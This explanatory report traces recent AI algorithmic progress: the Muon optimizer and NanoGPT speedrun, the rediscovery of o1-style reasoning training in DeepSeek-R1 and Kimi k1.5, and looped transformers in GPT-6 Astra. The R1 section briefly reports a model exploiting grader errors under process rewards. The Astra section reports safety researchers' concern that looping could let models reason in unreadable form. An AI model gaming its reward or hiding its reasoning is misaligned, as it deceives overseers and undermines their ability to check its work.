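Most of Muon's parts already existed. The Newton-Schulz iteration goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz, and in 2018 Google researchers published Shampoo, an optimizer that also treats layers as matrices. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using a Newton-Schulz iteration inside Shampoo and worked out the theory of a simplified version. Bernstein sent a draft to Jordan, which led him to try such iterations. Jordan's contribution was to apply the iteration after momentum, find coefficients that reduced the compute it needed, and show in an open competition that the combination was faster. He had made many of these choices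 in an earlier speedrun on image recognition.

### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Moonshot AI published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* in February 2025, four months after the speedrun record. *MuonAll* (2025) describes two changes that Moonshot made for larger models. One was weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero. The other was a correction for the size of the layer. An orthogonal matrix with A rows and B columns has entries with a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so without a correction the parameters of a large layer would move less than those of a small one. Moonshot multiplies the update by

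0.2 · √max(A, B),

which makes the typical entry 0.2 in every layer, similar to an update from AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that now includes Muon, offers this correction as an option and notes that it lets developers keep the learning rate and weight decay that they tuned for AdamW. That makes switching much easier.

Moonshot trained a model called Moonlight this way, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The company claimed that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss.

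In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. At this scale Muon could make attention scores grow out of control, so Moonshot added a safeguard that shrinks the query and key weights whenever a score passes a limit. It called the combination MuonClip and reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss that can damage a run. This is good evidence that Muon can train a very large model reliably, but there was no matching run with AdamW to measure how much compute Muon saved.

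Jordan had published the code, so other developers could try Muon immediately. METR lists GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, among those trained with it. Essential AI, the company of transformer co-inventor Ashish Vaswani, found that Muon works especially well when each update uses a large batch of text.

Moonshot was also lucky with its software, according to *Dion3* (2026). Muon needs a layer's whole matrix, while large training systems usually split it across many GPUs. The software available at the time stored data in a way that suited Muon, though later versions stopped doing so. K2 also has many small matrices instead of a few huge ones, which kept the extra calculation manageable. A laboratory with a different design would have had to do more engineering to get the same benefit.

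### Whether the gains last at scale

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested ten carefully tuned optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon and the other fastest optimizers all treated layers as matrices, but their speed-up over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest. Earlier studies had often claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Wen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to poorly tuned baselines, and note that comparisons made before the end of training can misidentify the best optimizer.

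Larger tests suggest that Muon's advantage persists beyond about 3 billion parameters, the size at which it would disappear if it kept shrinking at this rate. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimizers on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion are active per token. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let a developer spread one training run over more GPUs. Muon's advantage in a frontier training run is therefore probably real but closer to Wen and colleagues' 1.1 than to Moonshot's 2, unless the laboratory uses very large batches.

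The speedrun's improvements as a whole also seem to help somewhat less in larger models. In January 2025 Jordan scaled the speedrun code up to a model with 350 million parameters, which trained 12 times as fast as Karpathy's version, compared with 15 times for the small model at that point. In an earlier test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached GPT-2's score on a test of everyday reasoning for $233 instead of $576, a factor of 2.5. The small model was then training three to four times as fast as its baseline. The earlier test measured cost rather than time, but both tests suggest that most of the gain carried over. Karpathy says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, the project that matched GPT-2 for $73, came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

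The largest models in these tests are far smaller than frontier models. Jordan expects some techniques to fail at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores.

The 31-fold gain from small steps conflicts less than it appears to with the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the changes separating an early transformer from a modern one gave a combined factor of only 1.3. Karpathy's baseline reproduces a model from 2019, so contestants made about seven years of progress in two. Gundlach calculates that the gain since 2019 averages 1.6-fold a year, almost exactly his group's estimate for training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

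The match is partly a coincidence, because his group's figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which came before 2019. For 2019 to 2023 alone, his group's experiments predict a gain of 2.85, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun techniques work only at one model size, and that his group missed some real innovations. He also found no speedrun idea that clearly becomes more valuable with scale. Dozens of small improvements can add up to a large gain in a small model, but that gain probably stays constant or shrinks in larger models, while the transformer's advantage grows.

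### AI agents as contestants

In mid-2025, AI agents still struggled to repeat records that people had already set. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents built on reasoning models such as R1 and o3-mini could reproduce each record from the one before it. The agents fell short of the human speed-ups even when they were given a detailed explanation of the changes.

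In September 2025 a system from the company Hiverge shared the credit for a record, and by March 2026 three more systems had done the same. All four made small improvements. *Aster* (2026) puts the gains at 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster. In eight attempts, Aster cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how low-level code used memory. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had overlooked for months. METR rates none of the four contributions as deep, but says much the same of recent human records. A person also shares the credit for each record, and METR could not tell how much guidance the systems had received or how many attempts had failed.

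In June 2026, a system from the company Recursive made a larger improvement, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds (2.8%), according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds.

Agents have gone further on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.7) work on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs, and Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But people intervened about 100 times, and a key ingredient, a variant called Contra-Muon, came from a human contestant's public submission. When Prime Intellect required the agents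 to propose new ideas, none of their proposals beat the baseline.

A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, cut off the agents' internet access. Across 153 runs with 18 models, the agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry had by then reached 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap, and Opus 5 came second with 54%. Most of the models found similar ideas. The better ones repeated borderline experiments, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped.

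No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones. The models may have learned about those techniques in training, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can test and combine known ideas than that they could have invented Muon.

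## Reasoning models from o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1, the first reasoning model, yet two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, matched its mathematics scores about four months after its announcement. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its training rewards chains that end in a correct answer. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The ideas behind the two Chinese models were already public by then, but nobody had publicly shown how well they worked together in a large training run.

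### What was public before o1

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a language model solves more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt includes worked examples with intermediate steps. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect without any examples. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing a longer answer lets it do more calculation and keep intermediate results in the text.

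STaR, published by Zelikman and colleagues in March 2022, built a training loop around prompting. A model writes solutions to problems with known answers, a program keeps the solutions whose final answers are correct, and the model trains on those before trying again. This closely resembles Expert Iteration, but uses an answer key instead of tree search.

OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained a second model to give such step-by-step grades, called process rewards. This second model picked the best of many candidate solutions more reliably than a model trained only on whether the final answer was right. In February 2024 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath, which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses fewer computing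 resources than the standard one, PPO. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without this network by comparing several answers to the same question.

In the summer of 2024, Brown et al. and Snell et al. studied how much a model improves when it spends more compute on each answer, for instance by making many attempts. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that every major laboratory was publishing such work by then. It also counts the process-reward paper and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his poker programs, among the signs that a reasoning model was coming. Those signs are easier to see in hindsight. The literature review in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

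### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. Two graphs showed the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for compute used in answering. OpenAI also wrote that the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails.

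GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, while o1-preview solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74.4%. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only to 13.4%, so repetition alone could not have closed the gap.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's algorithm, rewards, training problems, size or compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. The reasons it gave included wanting to monitor chains that it had not trained to look acceptable, and "competitive advantage". Hiding the chains prevented rivals from collecting them through the product and training on them.

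This left outsiders with several possible explanations. OpenAI might simply have sampled answers and rewarded the correct ones, or it might have used process rewards, a tree search like AlphaGo's, or special training in self-correction. The announcement gave some evidence for a more elaborate method, because o1 reached 93% on the AIME when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

Whether o1 was a discontinuity depends on the measure. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models are estimated to have gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Leading laboratories had been raising training compute four- to fivefold a year, so this gain amounts to about a year and a half of growth, too little to count as a discontinuity. The jump on competition mathematics was much larger, but earlier models had scored so low that there was hardly a trend to compare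 it with. OpenAI's smooth curves also suggest gradual improvement inside the company.

### Three open accounts

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Tülu 3 with its data and code on 21 November 2024. Tülu 3 was a recipe for turning Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models into assistants. Its last stage was "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which the model receives a reward only if a program can confirm that its answer is correct. Ai2 used it on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. This stage brought modest gains, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 42.0% to 43.7%. Ai2 had published a very simple form of the reward that DeepSeek would use, although it wasn't trying to reproduce o1's long chains of thought.

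In the same month, DeepSeek offered a preview called R1-lite-preview and let users read its chains of thought. According to the company's own figures, given in *Reasoning Revealed*, the model scored 52.5% on the AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, and did better than o1-preview on three of six benchmarks. DeepSeek published the method two months later, on 20 January 2025, when it released the weights of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. On the same day, Moonshot AI, the laboratory that later trained Kimi K2 with Muon, announced Kimi k1.5 and published a detailed paper but not the weights.

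| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among people | 62 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 94 |

The developers reported these scores themselves, and DeepSeek took o1's from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. The two models still performed similarly on new mathematics problems, though. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

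R1 trailed o1 on other tests. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. On a test of editing code in several languages, R1 scored 53.3% and o1 scored 61.7%. Cloutier and colleagues' composite of reasoning benchmarks put R1 12.1 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025. The Chinese laboratories had therefore matched o1 in the subjects where a program can check the answer, but not in everything.

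Moonshot worked separately from DeepSeek but used a very similar method. After a warm-up on worked examples, Kimi k1.5 wrote several answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Both companies left out process rewards, tree search and a second network to predict rewards, all of which would have complicated training. Moonshot also allowed chains of thought of up to 128,000 tokens and added a penalty for needless length.

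### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been through pretraining only. It gave the model no worked examples, just an instruction to write its reasoning between two markers and then the answer. One step of training went as follows:

1. The program selects 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each.
2. A rule checks every answer. For mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and for programming it runs the code on test cases. Following the required format earns a reward too.
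3. The algorithm scores each answer against the others in its group.
4. It makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely. A limit on the size of each change, and a small penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model, keep the training stable.
5. The updated model answers the next 32 questions.

The score of answer *i*, which researchers call its advantage, is

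Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Suppose that a model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer then scores 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

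If a share *p* of the answers is correct, each correct answer scores √((1 − p)/p), so rarer successes have more influence. A single success among eight attempts scores +2.65, while each of seven successes scores +0.38. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal. The questions therefore have to be ones the model answers correctly only some of the time.

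After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought had grown much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" had become five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" at which the model began to use "wait" far more often while rechecking its work. The word's frequency spiked after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which produced a jump in both length and accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of the change in style came from the higher limit.

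R1-Zero was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in one chain. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages:

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Base model after a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
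| Training on 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Final reinforcement learning, partly on human preferences | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was already nearly as good at mathematics as the final model. The later training stages made the model pleasant to use and much better at programming.

DeepSeek also tried process rewards and tree search, two of the more elaborate methods that outsiders had suspected behind o1, but neither worked. Process rewards required someone to define a single step of reasoning and judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the grader's errors. Go offers a limited number of moves, but the possible continuations of a text multiply so fast that DeepSeek had to restrict the tree search, which then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The company also couldn't train a good enough value network to guide the search. AlphaGo Zero's training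 loop had depended on both the search and the value network, but R1-Zero needed neither, because the model could learn from a correct answer among 16 attempts.

### How independent the rediscovery was

OpenAI's staff were fairly generous about DeepSeek's method. In late January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at the company, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", in a post that BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduces.

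Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that, in the same week, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, offered a more innocent explanation, that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work.

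Chen's remark and the accusation are compatible, since a laboratory can find a training method independently and still use a competitor's outputs as data. DeepSeek answered the accusation when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in September 2025. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text on purpose.

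Those web pages probably didn't include o1's reasoning, because the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, and OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought even after that. Older OpenAI models could still have contributed, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o also write out steps when they solve problems.

DeepSeek ran a control experiment to test whether its method depended on OpenAI's outputs. It applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version of the model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The experiment shows that the method works without any text from o1. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so the experiment doesn't rule out that OpenAI's outputs contributed to R1's full result.

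Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely certain either, but thought that replications by other laboratories meant copying was not needed to explain the results. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as one could expect from any publication. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

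The timing is further evidence of independent work. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1-preview came out and released R1-lite-preview ten weeks after. Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, and it scored 50.0% on the AIME in DeepSeek's tests. Several groups had probably started before OpenAI's announcement. They worked independently of OpenAI's method, but from September they knew from its result that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a large training run. Nobody knows how long they would have taken without that knowledge.

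### New ability, or better use of an old one

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning does more than unlock this existing potential.

Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University opened it in April with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues inferred that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and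 narrows the range of solutions it tries.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

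One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (June 2025) used another model to check the reasoning and counted only correct answers reached by sound reasoning. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

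Researchers at Nvidia argued that the earlier experiments had been too short. In *ProRL* (May 2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model never solved, even with many attempts, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, so the experiment is better evidence of what further training can add to a small reasoning model than of what it can add to a model fresh from pretraining.

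*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, June 2025) also supports Yue and colleagues. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, its score on MATH rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from behavior the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families, such as Llama, which suggests that Qwen's pretraining was unusual and that experiments on Qwen alone are a weak basis for general claims.

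DeepSeek's experience also indicates that much depends on the base model. Its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on the AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved a great deal. Qwen2-Math-7B, which also had only 7 billion parameters, improved too, perhaps because Alibaba had trained it specifically on mathematics.

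GRPO's formula is a reason to expect this dependence. A model earns no reward for correctness on a question it never answers correctly, so it can only start learning from problems it sometimes solves. It can progress to harder problems if what it learns carries over to them. For example, a model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The first model already had the ability in principle, but nobody could have sampled enough answers to see it.

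For long tasks, then, the two sides may disagree more about what to call a trained model's abilities than about what the model can do. On short problems, the evidence so far suggests that most of the early gains came from abilities the base model already had. If so, any laboratory with a strong base model could expect to get much of o1's improvement once it knew the training method.

### What spread and what did not

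The recipe spread within days. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported on 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, that a model with 7 billion parameters could develop long chains of thought and self-correction when trained on only 8,000 mathematics problems. By September, Sun thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have taken some inspiration from R1.

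Reasoning ability also spread through R1's outputs. DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on its 800,000 examples, and the one with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME, more than o1-preview had. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after training on these examples, compared with 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without them. Small laboratories could therefore get better results by training on R1's outputs than by repeating its training. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that anyone could now use R1 to turn another sufficiently powerful base model into a reasoner.

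A laboratory that wanted to do the training itself first needed a strong base model. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. The base model had cost about $6 million, and neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Reinforcement learning at this stage cost much less than pretraining. OpenAI's curves implied that more reinforcement learning would keep improving results, which favoured the laboratories with the most chips. Altman responded to R1 by saying that compute was "more important now than ever before".

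Training tasks were harder to obtain than the algorithm. DeepSeek had 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. The official tests for thousands of the programming problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. It discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that incorrect solutions failed. Repairing real software was harder to train on because each attempt took so long to test. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it, and R1 fixed 49.2% of the problems on one software-repair benchmark, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary assistant built on the same base model.

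DeepSeek also shared some of its experience, including its failed attempts with tree search. Its paper reports that long training on a model's judgement of helpfulness raised the reward while programming skill declined, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 steps. OpenAI had shared nothing comparable with its rivals, so DeepSeek had to learn these lessons itself, whereas later groups could read about them. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the *Nature* referees, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

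DeepSeek still trailed OpenAI's best work. OpenAI had announced o3, o1's successor, in December 2024, a month before rivals published models that matched o1.

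## GPT-6 Astra and looped transformers

OpenAI kept the training method behind o1 secret, and rivals had to rediscover it. By contrast, the technique reportedly used in its flagship model GPT-6 Astra was already public. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September 2026. About two days earlier, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through some of its layers several times before producing the next token. Researchers described the technique in 2018, and by 2026 anyone could download models that used it. It is less clear why OpenAI would want it, because a careful study published a few months before the release had found looping a poor use of training compute.

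### What OpenAI confirmed

The Information relied on inside sources. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the "computation graph" in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means roughly the number of layers a token passes through in sequence, so a layer that runs three times counts three times.

Pachocki's statement gives a limit on depth but does not mention looping. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would also fit the statement, although he thinks it highly likely that Astra loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping. If that paraphrase is accurate, Astra loops at least some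 of its layers.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed how many layers Astra has, which of them repeat, how often, or how much the repetition helps. Pachocki promised more details later. His factor of two can't be converted into a layer count, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's depth either. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra as an illustration, but both figures are guesses.

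Pachocki was answering safety researchers who fear that, with enough loops, a model could do most of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read instead of in text. According to Kahn, several worried less about Astra than about other laboratories taking the technique further.

### How looping works

Suppose a model has four layers, and the middle two form a block that runs three times. Each token then takes this path, which Astral Codex Ten uses as its example:

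1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The first layer prepares the token's list of numbers. The block updates the list, then takes the result as input and updates it again with the same parameters. Many designs also feed the first layer's output into every pass, so that the block keeps access to the original input. After the third pass, the last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Unlike older recurrent networks, which repeat a calculation from one word to the next, a looped transformer repeats it on the same token.

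This model stores the parameters of four layers but needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with eight. It must also store the keys and values of earlier tokens separately for every pass, because the same layer produces different ones each time. Kahn writes that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. In the controlled comparisons below, looped models trained on fresh text saved about a quarter at most, and one comparison found a loss.

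### From Universal Transformers to Ouro

Dehghani and colleagues published *Universal Transformers* in 2018, a year after the original transformer. Two of them, Jakob Uszkoreit and Łukasz Kaiser, had also worked on the original. Their network applied a single layer repeatedly. After each step, a small trained function estimated whether a token needed more work, so difficult tokens could get more steps than easy ones.

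In February 2025 Geiping and colleagues tried the idea in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model they trained on 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could choose it later. According to Raschka, Huginn's score on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight passes, while its mathematics and programming scores improved with more. ByteDance's Ouro followed in October 2025, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, another open-weight model, in July 2026.

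| Model | Stored layers | Passes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8, of which 4 loop | 32 (adjustable) | 132 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped too little to be worth adding. Raschka writes in a shorter note that even with two passes, the model was only about 75% as token-efficient as a standard design, and calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak".

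OpenAI's competitors could therefore study working examples long before The Information's report, and some may already have been considering the technique. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report that relays TechCrunch's summary of The Information's article, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed it. This evidence is third-hand, and it doesn't show that either company trained a model with the technique.

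### What a repeated layer is worth

Huginn and Ouro matched much larger models on some tests, but comparisons by number of parameters ignore the extra calculation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, asked whether layers that run *r* times can replace *r* times as many different layers at the same compute. They built four designs that all have a depth of 20. Two layers at the start and two at the end run once, and the remaining depth of 16 comes from different amounts of looping:

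| Passes | Layers in the block | Parameters, relative to no looping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 2 | 31% |

At equal width, the four designs need almost the same calculation per token. The researchers trained 116 models of various widths with six compute budgets, from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and fitted one formula to all their losses:

L = E + A / (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^α + B / D^β

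This formula modifies Hoffmann's by splitting the parameters into those that run once (N₁) and those in the looped block (N₂). D is again the number of training tokens. The new exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ were 1, four passes through a layer would be as good as four different layers, and if it were 0, the extra passes would achieve nothing.

The best fit was φ = 0.46, with an uncertainty range of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes therefore make a block count for 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 times its parameters, while it costs four times as much to run. In one of the group's examples, a model with 410 million parameters loops about half of them four times. Its effective size is roughly

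205 + 1.9 × 205 ≈ 590 million,

close to the 580 million that Schwethelm and colleagues give. But its training costs as much as that of an ordinary model with

205 + 4 × 205 ≈ 1,000 million

parameters. A developer with that budget would get a lower loss by training the ordinary model.

The looped models' disadvantage also showed no sign of disappearing at larger scale. With four passes, their loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary models' across the six budgets. In another pair of runs, with about 20 times the largest budget, the difference was 0.061. But those runs used only 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

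### The studies that found a saving

Schwethelm and colleagues held calculation fixed, but their looped models had far fewer parameters. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, argues that the missing parameters, rather than looping itself, may explain the looped models' higher loss. The researchers therefore compared models with the same calculation per token, total parameters, and memory for keys and values.

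The researchers used mixture-of-experts models, which can add subnetworks called experts to gain parameters without extra calculation per token. One of their ordinary models had 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. In the looped version, the middle six layers ran twice. The researchers reduced the width to 1,056 to offset the additional calculation, then increased the number of experts to 288 to replace the parameters lost by narrowing the model.

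Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped design reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute. The reduction grew with scale and was largest on code. Looping the middle half of the layers twice worked better than looping all of them, or looping three or four times.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) suggests why experts matter. In an ordinary looped model, each pass uses the same parameters. With experts, the model can send a token to different experts on the second pass and so use parameters that the first pass did not. The researchers, who work at Meta, also found that the benefit of extra passes approaches a ceiling, and that adding experts raises it. A formula with such a ceiling, fitted to models with up to eight passes, predicted the loss at 16 passes more accurately than a power law like Schwethelm's.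 Schwethelm and colleagues describe their power law as an approximation for small numbers of passes.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, a third group, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), trained models with few passes at first and added more later, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns early and complex ones late. With 10²⁰ FLOP, an ordinary transformer needed 1.36 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Most of this gain came from rescaling the numbers between groups of layers and adding the first group's output back in, which improved an ordinary transformer by a factor of 1.25 without any looping. That leaves a factor of about 1.09 for looping and adding passes during training combined. Giving each added pass its own parameters instead of repeating the old ones raised the total gain to 1.55.

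These savings are small compared with the usual pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a saving of 6.8% equals about three weeks of progress, and a saving of 18.0% about nine. The saving might be larger at Astra's scale, since it grew with compute in both studies, but nobody has published a test at that scale. On the public evidence, looping would explain only a small part of Astra's performance. Raschka likewise expects better training recipes and data to have mattered more than looping.

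### Why OpenAI might loop anyway

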